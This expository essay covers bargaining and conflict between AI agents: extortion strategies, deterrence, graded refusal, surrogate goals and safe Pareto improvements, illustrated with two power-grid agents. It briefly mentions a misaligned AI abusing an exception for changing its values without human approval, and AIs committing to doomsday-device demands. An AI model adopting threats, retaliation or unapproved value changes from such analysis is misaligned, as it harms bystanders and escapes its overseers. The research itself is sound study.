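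But adapting is the right response to an extorter that will never change, because it earns more than any other policy in the table. Press and Dyson distinguish between players that only climb toward a higher score and players with a "theory of mind", who understand that the extorter might change its strategy. For the second kind, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with less. If the victim goes back to constant defection, it earns 0.91 fewer points per round and the extorter earns 2.73 fewer. If 100 rounds of refusal persuaded the extorter to cooperate fairly, the victim would recover its losses in another 84 rounds, but refusal achieves nothing if the extorter has fixed its strategy.

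The side that adapts less gains the advantage. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) simulated two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better at first, but the hosts eventually evolved to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. An agent with a fixed policy might gain a similar advantage over one that learns from every encounter, although the simulation modelled natural selection rather than trained software.

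Extortion does much worse within a single population, because successful extorters multiply, meet one another and earn no surplus. With the parameters Hilbe and colleagues chose, extortion lost its advantage once the population had more than about ten members. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, also found that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, found that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies. Experiments with people have given conflicting results. An early laboratory study seemed to refute Press and Dyson's prediction, but *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) found what its title states.

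Extortion is therefore a poor model of how a large community of similar agents would end up behaving. It fits better when one agent depends on a counterpart that has little need to adapt, such as when a small supplier's agent deals with a dominant buyer's agent.

### Deterrence

Cold War strategists defended firmness mainly as a way to keep the peace, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argues that the hard part is keeping a threat from sounding like a bluff, because many territories are not worth a war. Nobody doubted that the British would defend their own beaches, but going to war over Poland was a policy choice, and an enemy could reasonably wonder whether they would make it.

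A threat can also deter when the side making it is not sure to win. In Schelling's account, the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the likely Soviet reaction made intervening not worth the risk, even though the West did not think the Soviet Union was stronger or would suffer less in a war. By the same reasoning, the eastern grid agent could deter a more capable western one if it could make the western agent lose more from an intrusion than it gained.

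In Jervis's deterrence model, concessions can cause a war that firmness would have prevented. An MIT course handout based on his work, *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, sets out the steps. One state makes a concession, hoping the other will behave better. The other concludes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes more demands and backs them with more threats. The first state eventually stops conceding and warns that it will fight, but the other has learned to ignore such warnings, so it goes too far and triggers a war.

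Some invented numbers show how this could happen between the two grids. The western agent would gain 5 from a larger share of the line and lose 20 in a fight, so it makes the demand only if it thinks the eastern agent is more than 80% likely to give way. Its estimate starts at 50% and rises to 90% after the eastern agent gives way on two minor matters. It now expects to gain 2.5 on average, so it demands capacity that eastern hospitals need. The eastern agent was always going to fight over that capacity, but its earlier concessions led the western agent to expect otherwise.

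This is a problem for any agent that forgives up to a private limit, including one with the kind of loss budget Roman and colleagues propose. Its opponent sees a long record of patience and then a sudden refusal. Publishing the limit would remove the surprise, but an exploiter would then know how far it can safely go.

According to the handout, concessions are also riskier when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, when its claim is illegitimate, when it is strong enough to assume that its threats won the concession, and when the thing conceded helps it take more later. For the grid agents, giving the neighbour extra power for one night would be much safer than giving it administrator access.

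Deterrence can justify fighting at a loss. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) compares this to a chain store that cuts its prices to ruin a small rival. The store loses more in the price war than the rival could have taken from it, but it hopes to discourage other challengers. If the eastern agent loses 40 by responding to an attack and saves 10, it breaks even only if the response deters three more attacks of the same size. This works only if other agents see the response and believe the eastern agent would do it again.

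Jervis doubts that states lose as much by backing down as they fear. The United States fought in Vietnam largely because it feared that losing would lead other countries to fall to communism and make it look irresolute, and he writes that neither fear came true after its defeat. He is also struck by how little either superpower suffered from retreats it had thought damaging and dangerous. These cases weaken the claim that one concession leads to many others, at least when the state that concedes remains strong. They don't show how opponents would treat an agent whose policy is to concede every time.

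### When the other side sees aggression

Deterrence also requires the other side to recognise a response as punishment for something it did. Jervis reports that Richard Perle, a former American assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. Perle reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, the country would need the weapons, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted money. This leaves out the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union would see the weapons as a threat, which is how Jervis's spiral model begins.

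During the Korean War, American troops advanced toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he assumed the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders attributed this to China's constant hostility.

Even an opponent that understands the message may find it harder to back down after the punishment starts. Jervis quotes a 1953 estimate in which American intelligence analysts judged that the communist governments in the same war would probably accept an armistice if they clearly saw in advance the consequences of refusing. But once the attacks began, their power and prestige would be at stake, and accepting would be much more difficult.

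A firm agent should explain its policy before anyone tests it. The eastern agent could announce that it will cut off any server that sends unauthorised commands to a controller, and will restore the connection only after both sides have investigated. An innocent western agent would then know why its server went offline, and a hostile one would know what to expect. The announcement helps only if the eastern agent can reliably tell an intrusion from an accident, or if its response is mild enough for an innocent neighbour to tolerate.

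### How one agent's softness can harm others

The arguments so far concern the agent that yields, but a comment under Yudkowsky's post extends them to everyone else. In its example, agents bargain by simultaneously stating which deals they would accept. Most insist on a fair deal, but a few would accept an unfair one. If an agent loses nothing when its demand is rejected, even one agent that would accept an unfair deal gives all the others a reason to ask for more. When two of these greedier agents meet, their demands are incompatible, and both lose a great deal.

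In the four-round example, an agent that makes the greedy offer gets 14 from those who yield and 8 from those who refuse, while an agent that offers the fair deal gets 12 from both. The greedy offer does better only if more than two-thirds of the others yield. But if the greedy agent lost only half a point when refused, because it could quickly return with a fair offer, greed would do better once more than 20% of the others yielded. This matches the comment's conclusion that the other side must lose enough from a refusal that a few soft agents can't make greed worthwhile.

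Now suppose that of 100 agents, 70 always yield, 10 insist on fairness, and 20 are opportunists who do whatever earns them the most points. Since 70% is above the threshold, the opportunists become greedy and average about 12.2 points per match. The yielding agents fall from 12 to about 11.4, because they get 9 whenever they meet an opportunist. The fair agents do worse, at about 11.2, because they refuse the opportunists' offers and get 8. If only 60 agents had yielded, the opportunists would not have gained by being greedy, and everyone would have kept 12.

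In this example, yielding hurts the firm agents more than the agents that yield. That gives the population argument its moral force, but it also shows why firmness is hard to sustain. A single yielding agent can't change the opportunists' behaviour, and would only lower its own score by becoming firm. But if all 70 yielding agents were copies of one large AI developer's model, the developer could change them together and bring greed below the threshold.

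The harm to others disappears if opportunists can recognise which agents yield. They would make greedy offers to those agents and fair ones to everybody else, so the yielding agents would bear the whole loss. Hilbe and colleagues mention strategies that extort only opponents without a particular tag. Recognition should be fairly easy when thousands of agents run on the same well-known model, so the population argument applies best to anonymous markets.

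### When two firm agents meet

Firmness works badly when both sides are firm about incompatible demands. In the table above, two extorters earn 1 point each when they could have had 3. Yudkowsky points out that the same can happen between honest agents with different ideas of fairness, like those Baumann describes. If one refuses the 12–12 deal and the other refuses 9–14, both get 8.

Jervis analyses this danger using the game of Chicken, in which even surrender is better than war. He argues that war should not occur in this game while either side can still back down at the last minute, and that it occurs when one or both have irrevocably committed themselves in the mistaken belief that the other will yield. But giving up the ability to back down also makes a threat hard to dismiss as a bluff. An AI agent's owner may be able to give it up more thoroughly than a government can, by publishing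 the agent's code and preventing later changes. If two owners do this before seeing each other's demands, nobody may be able to stop the conflict.

An agent can reduce this risk by being firm about wrongs and flexible about its exact share. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes one such strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, called CAPRI, which never lets an opponent outscore it in the long run, yet returns to cooperation with a copy of itself after a mistake. It bases each move on the previous three rounds, punishes an unprovoked defection once, and accepts punishment for its own errors. In evolutionary simulations, it outperformed other strategies across many population sizes and payoffs.

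CAPRI has an easier task than most bargainers because the game is symmetrical, so both players can see that 3 points each is fair. Two grid operators dividing a power line's capacity have no such obvious answer. Yudkowsky's proposal is meant for cases like theirs. It lets an agent accept less than it thinks is fair, as long as the other side also gets less than that fair deal would have given it.

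## Conceding at a cost to the exploiter, and making conflict less destructive

Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. This limits what an exploiter can gain. Another approach is for the two sides to make the same demands they otherwise would, but arrange in advance for any fight to do less damage if bargaining fails.

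### Accepting less when the other side loses too

In Yudkowsky's four-round game, East thinks the 12 points each from full cooperation are fair, and refuses the (9, 14) deal. Suppose West honestly believes that (12, 12) favours East and that (11, 13) would be fair. (Yudkowsky uses these figures, though West could get only 12.67 if East got 11. The argument doesn't depend on this.) If East accepts, other agents gain a reason to claim the same belief. If both sides insist, they defect throughout and get 8 each.

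Yudkowsky suggests that they settle on something like (10, 11), which gives both more than the 8 they would get from constant defection. They could reach it with a lottery that gives a 45% chance of full cooperation, a 35% chance of constant defection and a 20% chance of the (9, 14) deal. West gets 11, less than the 12 it would have had by accepting East's fair deal, so it gains nothing from its different idea of fairness. In West's view, it also hasn't rewarded East for being greedy, since East gets 10 and West thought East deserved 11.

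| Deal (East, West) | East's response | Effect on West, compared with the fair deal |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | Accept | None |
| 9, 14 | Refuse | West would gain 2 |
| 11, 13 | Refuse | West would gain 1 |
| 10, 11 | Accept | West loses 1 |
| 8, 8 | Fall back on this if nothing else works | West loses 4 |

To use the rule, an agent can prepare a list of deals that get steadily less fair to itself and worse for the other side. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Suppose West thinks (94, 106) is fair, and its own list continues (93, 104), (92, 102). The two lists meet at (88, 94). The agents lose 18 of the 200 available points because they disagreed about 6. But West has no reason to exaggerate. If it claimed that (90, 110) was fair, the lists would meet at (80, 90), and West would be 4 points worse off.

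A commenter under Yudkowsky's post proposed a less wasteful version, in which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. Here that would be (94, 100), which both prefer to (88, 94). But neither side's own payoff then depends on what it says, so an agent loses nothing by announcing that the other deserves very little. Another commenter calls agents that would do this "pirates" and points out that even a tiny penalty for unfairness deters them.

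*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's rule and uses an example to show how large the penalty should be. Full cooperation gives two players 1 each, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each lets the other have at most 0.8, minus a tenth of its own shortfall from 1.1. Both end up with about 0.77, compared with 0.8 if there were no penalty and 0.5 if the penalty were half the shortfall. A mild penalty therefore reduces honest agents' payoffs only slightly, but it may be too weak in a population where many others would yield to a greedy demand.

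The rule also fails if the exploiter can make up its losses elsewhere. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buyer who can get only half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price. The buyer makes up this loss by getting the same offer next door, and ends up with all the paperclips it wanted at the low price. A developer that runs thousands of copies of one agent should worry about this, because an exploiter could take a small unfair deal from each copy.

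### Refusing some of the time

Some disputes have no deal between the fair one and the unfair one. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder can only accept the proposed division or leave both sides with nothing. Later writing that builds on Yudkowsky's rule proposes graded refusal, in which the responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability low enough that the proposer gains no more on average than by making a fair one.

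Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units, a fair share is 5, and the proposer offers 3 and keeps 7. If the responder accepts with probability 5/7, the proposer expects 7 × 5/7 = 5, the same as from a fair offer. The responder should accept slightly less often, so that the proposer does better by being fair. The table gives the limits for different offers.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder expects about | Proposer expects about |
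|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% (always accept) | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 5 |

A responder that refused every offer below 5 would deter greedy proposers just as well, but it would get nothing from those that made unfair offers anyway. Some will, because they are badly designed, have committed themselves too early, or sincerely think that 3 is fair. With graded refusal, the responder gets something from these proposers, and still no proposer gains by making an unfair offer. The responder can also add a slightly larger margin for worse offers, so that a proposer always does better by being less greedy.

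### When refusal starts a conflict

In the ultimatum game, a refusal destroys only the 10 units being divided. But if the eastern grid agent refuses a demand for transmission capacity, the western agent may cut the line, and both owners could lose far more than the capacity was worth. The arithmetic can be extended to this case, although the formulas below are an illustration and don't come from the literature.

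Let L be what the conflict costs each side. A proposer who keeps 7 now expects 7(1 − r) − Lr when the responder refuses with probability r. This is no more than 5 as long as r is at least

r = 2/(7 + L)

If L is 0, the responder has to refuse 29% of the time, as before. If L is 93, it has to refuse only 2% of the time, because even a small chance of losing 93 outweighs the extra 2 units.

Whenever the responder refuses, it gives up an offer of 3 and also loses L. Because it refuses only some of the time, its average loss is 2(3 + L)/(7 + L), which stays below 2 however destructive the conflict is. A responder offered 3 can therefore always expect to end up with more than 1, while one that refused every time would end up with −L. The responder's owner gets nearly the full deterrent effect of a war, with an average loss that can't exceed the amount in dispute.

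Third parties may lose much more. If a conflict does them harm X, their expected loss is 2X/(7 + L), which has no upper limit because the calculation gives the agents no reason to care about X. The last column of the table assumes that X is 1,000.

| Cost of conflict to each side (L) | Chance of refusal needed | Responder's expected cost of refusing | Expected harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
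| 0 | 29% | 0.86 | 286 |
| 13 | 10% | 1.6 | 100 |
| 93 | 2% | 1.92 | 20 |
| 993 | 0.2% | 1.99 | 2 |

The policy is worst for bystanders when the fighters lose little by fighting. Two operators with good insurance might lose little from a blackout that shuts down hospitals in both countries, so they would have to risk such blackouts often to deter each other. Compensating the victims afterwards wouldn't prevent the harm.

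A 2% chance of conflict per unfair demand keeps the overall risk low only if such demands are rare. They should be rare if proposers know the policy and respond to it. Otherwise, unfair demands may be common, and 50 of them would bring a 64% chance of at least one conflict.

### What graded refusal requires

The responder needs an idea of what is fair, and Yudkowsky explicitly assumes a "magical" solution to this part of the problem. There is no common scale for comparing how much two agents value an outcome, so payoffs of (12, 12) only look equal. If a responder thinks it deserves 6 of the 10 units and the proposer offers 5, believing that to be fair, the responder should accept just under 80% of the time, and about one in five of their negotiations will fail. If each would instead lose 93 units in a conflict, about 1% of these negotiations will end in a fight, even though both agents meant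 to be fair. The responder would benefit from publishing its idea of fairness, because others could then offer a little extra to be safe.

The responder also has to estimate how much the proposer would lose in a conflict. Suppose it believes the proposer would lose 93, and so refuses 2% of the time, but the proposer would actually lose only 13. The proposer then expects 6.6 from the unfair offer, well above the 5 it would get from a fair one. This gives exploiters a reason to exaggerate how badly a conflict would hurt them. An uncertain responder can refuse more often than the formula requires, but it will then start more conflicts.

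Finally, others have to believe that the responder will carry out its refusals. When the random draw comes up "refuse", the responder would lose 93 units by refusing but get 3 by accepting, so it will be tempted to draw again. Its record is weak evidence that it will refuse, because an agent that refuses 2% of the time still has about a 36% chance of accepting 50 demands in a row, just as an agent that never refuses would. The proposer would need to inspect the responder's code, and the two could generate the random number together so that neither could rig it.

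All of this assumes that the proposer learns the policy before it makes its demand. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni points out that two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before seeing the other's demand. An AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the demands turned out to be incompatible, but it may worry that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more. Agents that bargain in ways they consider sensible could therefore still end up in a conflict, so it also matters how destructive the conflict would be.

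### Keeping the demands and changing the conflict

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies to claim the desert, they go to war and each gets a payoff of -3. If one claims it and the other only defends its existing borders, the claimant gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither claims it, each gets 1.

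The countries don't know how their representatives will play this game, and they don't want to tell them how much to demand. Each country can still tell its representative not to raise an army, and to send only a political leader if the representative chooses to claim the desert. If both leaders turn up, there is no war and each country gets 1. But each country also tells its representative to treat that outcome as if it were as bad as a war.

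| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 (really 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should be just as cautious about claiming the desert. The outcome for the countries changes only if the representatives would have gone to war, in which case each country gets 1 instead of losing 3. In one natural equilibrium of the original game, each side claims the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1 in 16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that expected payoff to 1.

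Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because no country can end up worse off than under the original instructions, whatever the representatives would have done. They assume that the representatives ignore options that are always worse than some other option, and that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

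Two players can accept a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing about who would have won, which avoids a problem that blocks many ordinary compromises. In Chicken, for example, the players might agree to toss a coin to decide who gives way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that neither will want to if each expects the other to back down, and that both have a reason to claim they expect this even if they don't.

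### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will threaten something the principal doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann first published it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and compared the added goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attackers away from the real target.

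*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that bargains for him, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to succeed and costs her the same to carry out, but if Bob's agent refuses, Bob's business is not harmed.

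Suppose the agent gives in to 60% of such threats, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales. Without the surrogate goal, the campaigns Alice carries out cost him an average of $400 per threat, and with it they cost him nothing. He still has to leave the market 60% of the time, so a surrogate goal doesn't make an agent any less exploitable. Alice would have reason to resist a change that made the agent refuse every threat, because she would lose her chance of getting what she wants, but a surrogate goal takes nothing from her.

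If both threats cost Alice the same, she has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni suggests making it slightly cheaper for her, for example by having Bob's agent treat $99 burned as seriously as $100 of advertising. The balance may be hard to get right, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as an obstacle, because neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. For example, if the advertisements would also bring Alice $30 of new business, their net cost to her is only $70, and she will prefer them to burning $99.

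Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same, and gave the model a choice between giving in and refusing. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much worse than two other methods. One was to fine-tune the model on examples. The other split the task into three separate conversations:

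1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that the other side would otherwise have made.
3. In a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The separation keeps the model from reasoning that it can safely refuse because the threat is harmless. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, go out of its way to stop strangers from burning money. The other methods had strong undesirable effects for some models and tests.

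The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so a developer could probably do better today. The experiments measured only how the threatened agent responds, so they don't show that a real threatener would trust the surrogate goal enough to switch to threatening it.

### Renegotiation programs

Two agents can also agree on a milder form of conflict without changing their goals. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, analyse agents that submit computer programs to bargain for them, where each program can read the other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and some extra steps:

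1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the ordinary strategy.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs followed their ordinary strategies.
3. If the result would be wasteful for both sides, propose a replacement that is at least as good for each of them.
4. If both programs propose the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, go ahead with the original result.

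In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs are negotiating over whose values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Without renegotiation, these incompatible demands would end in catastrophe. With renegotiation, each AI makes the same demand, but when the negotiation fails, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. One of them will probably still lose badly, but both have a better chance than if the device had gone off.

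The replacement can be much milder than this. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory and agree to a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. In one example, the territory is worth 100, one side would win the war 60% of the time, and the war would do 30 worth of damage to each side. Fighting then gives them 30 and 10 on average, while the lottery gives them 60 and 40. If they disagree about who would have won, DiGiovanni suggests that they simulate the war and honour the result.

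Renegotiation helps only against an opponent that bargains. When the eastern grid agent finds strange commands on its substation controller, it hasn't received a demand and may have no one to renegotiate with.

### Checking that the other side will keep its word

If Aliceland leaves its army at home and Bobbesia doesn't, Bobbesia gains 5 and Aliceland loses 5. So each country has to make its instructions depend on the other's and be able to check the other's. In the game that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, programs can read each other perfectly. They acknowledge this is an idealisation but expect some lessons to apply to weaker commitments, such as climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones, or contracts that execute automatically on a blockchain.

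DiGiovanni explains that an agent has to know both whether the other side will accept the milder conflict and what the other side would have demanded without the agreement, since it could otherwise use the agreement as cover for demanding more. Checking this is possible with a ten-line program, but probably not yet with a large neural network. Surrogate goals may be easier to verify. If an owner gives its agent a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to the agent, others might only need to confirm that the goal has changed.

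Some promises are simple enough that anyone can see when an agent breaks them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments of this kind, including disarmament, where a player promises not to take certain actions. The two grid operators could promise never to cut the shared line during a dispute, and each would know immediately if the other did. But discovering a broken promise is of little use if the victim can no longer respond.

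Better verification also helps aggressive agents. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that when agents can read each other's decision procedures, threats and rigid demands become more credible, and so more tempting.

### Agreeing on the replacement

Two agents may both want to avoid a destructive conflict and still disagree about what should replace it. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives the two principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot and then proposes that same slot as the replacement, they still disagree and there is still no meeting.

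They propose that each program announce a set of replacements it would accept, and that the programs choose from the overlap if there is one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by including a modest fallback in its set. The fallback gives each side the least it could get from any efficient outcome, which here is 1 each, from meeting in slot 3. Each principal would also have got this by giving way completely, so an agent can offer it without making its opponent better off than if the opponent had conceded. The reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's.

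The most important assumption is that neither player expects the other to bargain harder against agents that are willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this assumption mild because an opponent that can't get a better deal from such an agent has no obvious reason to treat it worse. But an agent might follow a crude rule, such as demanding more from any opponent that renegotiates at all, and DiGiovanni lists this as an objection that needs more research.

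### Keeping demands from rising

Making conflict less destructive can make each side more willing to risk it. In the scheduling game, an assistant that insists on its favourite slot gets 3 if the other gives way and 0 if the other also insists. Insisting is therefore better than giving way only when the other assistant gives way more than a quarter of the time. Once the assistants can fall back on slot 3, an assistant that insists gets at least 1 whatever the other does, and one that gives way never gets more than 1. Both should now insist, and they will usually end up with 1 each, although without the fallback one might have given way and let the other have 3.

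The definition of a safe Pareto improvement compares outcomes with the original strategies held fixed, so it doesn't protect agents whose strategies change because they expect the improvement. DiGiovanni acknowledges this danger and notes that one of the algorithms in the 2024 paper offers its fallback too freely. Making the offer conditional on how the other side bargains looks like a simple fix, but nobody has yet confirmed that it works.

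The agenda discusses two tests for whether an agent has avoided raising its demands because of an agreement to make conflict less destructive. Under participation independence, the agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart joins the agreement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, requiring the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't join. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone because it expects an agreement to make conflict harmless, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that this counterpart would refuse to join. It passes the first test but fails the second. If the counterpart does refuse, a harmful conflict is more likely than if nobody had thought of the agreement.

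Surrogate goals may prevent this if the principal adopts them early enough. An agent that already has the surrogate goal minds when someone carries out a surrogate threat, so it has a reason to keep its demands reasonable. If the principal sets the demands first and adds the goal later, it chooses those demands knowing it will be safe from the consequences.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper shows that leaving some of the danger in place can also keep demands in check. In their version of Chicken, each player loses 9 if both dare and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. One player can also concede outright, which would give the other 8 and leave it with 0, but it would never choose this on its own. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and commit to actions and side payments that depend on what they wrote.

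| What the players write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so in both games daring is the better choice only if the other player dares less than one time in six. To make the payoff for a double dare −2, they have to crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. If they agreed never to crash and changed nothing else, neither would have anything to lose by daring, because a player would get 5 instead of 4 by daring if the other swerved, and 3 either way if the other dared.

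Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoff, or sell outsiders a contract whose value depends on the outcome. With outside buyers, improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements much more often than earlier ones, and payments between players helped the most. Real agents would need a way to enforce all these commitments.

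### Preserving the option

DiGiovanni thinks that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophic conflict would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without any help. The agenda mainly focuses on the risk that an earlier mistake could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval, which is usually a sensible rule. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, though a misaligned AI might try to abuse this.

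The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on these questions in February 2026. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside participants wanted more conceptual work and more testing of models for clearly bad behaviour. The agenda includes plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to do this. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. This makes it harder to trust that later models will work everything out in time.

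These improvements are safe only for the parties to the agreement. Two companies that would otherwise fight a price war could both gain by dividing the market, but their customers would pay more. Replacing a war with a lottery would also benefit bystanders, but only because the war would have harmed them.

The effect on bystanders also depends on how the agreement changes deterrence. Suppose the two grid operators agree that a failed negotiation will lead to a month without power trading instead of a severed line, and the eastern agent uses graded refusal. Each operator's loss from a conflict falls from 93 to 13, so the eastern agent has to refuse 10% of unfair offers, up from 2%. If the harm to bystanders from each conflict falls from 1,000 to 50, their expected loss drops from 20 to 5. But if the harm falls only to 300, their expected loss rises to 30, because conflict is milder but five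 times as frequent.

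## How often an apparent attack is a mistake

The more often an apparent attack is a mistake, the less an agent gains by retaliating. In the power grid example, the eastern agent should retaliate only if the chance of a real attack is above 80%. That chance depends on how often the western agent attacks as well as how often it makes mistakes. Suppose the western agent makes one hostile-looking mistake a year. If it also attacks once every four years, 20% of apparent attacks are real, but if it attacks four times a year, 80% are.

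An apparent attack can be a mistake in several senses. An agent may intend something harmless but accidentally do something else, such as send a scan to the wrong address. It may deliberately do something its principal never authorised. Or the agent and its principal may both intend the act and think it fair, while the other side considers it exploitation. Retaliation has different effects in each case, and there is much better evidence on how to respond to accidents than to the other two.

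### Accidents in experiments with people

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. Games averaged about eight rounds. In most sessions, a computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they never learned whether the other player had meant to defect.

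When cooperation was worth at least 4 points to the recipient, players who saw a first defection cooperated again in the next round about two-thirds of the time. In sessions without errors, they did so 42% of the time. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Fudenberg and colleagues call cooperating after a first defection "leniency" and reserve "forgiveness" for a return to cooperation after a punishment, but leniency also counts as forgiveness as defined earlier.

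They then estimated which strategies people were using and calculated what each strategy would earn against that mix of opponents. The table gives the results in points per game, with an error rate of one in eight. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. The patient grim trigger permanently stops cooperating, but only after three consecutive rounds in which someone defected.

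| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Patient grim trigger | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

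With a benefit of 8, tit-for-two-tats earned 24% more than grim trigger but only 2% more than tit-for-tat. A player could therefore avoid most of the losses from accidents by either overlooking isolated defections or ending punishment quickly. With a benefit of 3, cooperation was worth so little that constant defection did best.

These figures are calculations, but players' actual earnings followed the same pattern. Players who seemed to defect constantly earned about 0.9 points less per round than the others when the benefit was 8, and about 0.1 points more when it was 3. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one later, successful attempt to repeat the study.

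Waiting for a second defection helps an agent tell an attack from a mistake. With a benefit of 8, about 23% of players always defected. If everyone else meant to cooperate in the first two rounds, a defection in the first round came from one of these players about 68% of the time, and two in a row came from one about 94% of the time. An agent with the 80% threshold from the grid example should therefore let the first defection pass and respond to the second.

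When the benefit was at least 5, a player who defected once on purpose and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people actually used. Hardly anyone tried this. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that it may not have fitted people's intuitions about cooperation, and the extra profit was small. An AI agent trained to maximise its score might well find this strategy, and if many agents did, giving everyone the benefit of the doubt would earn less.

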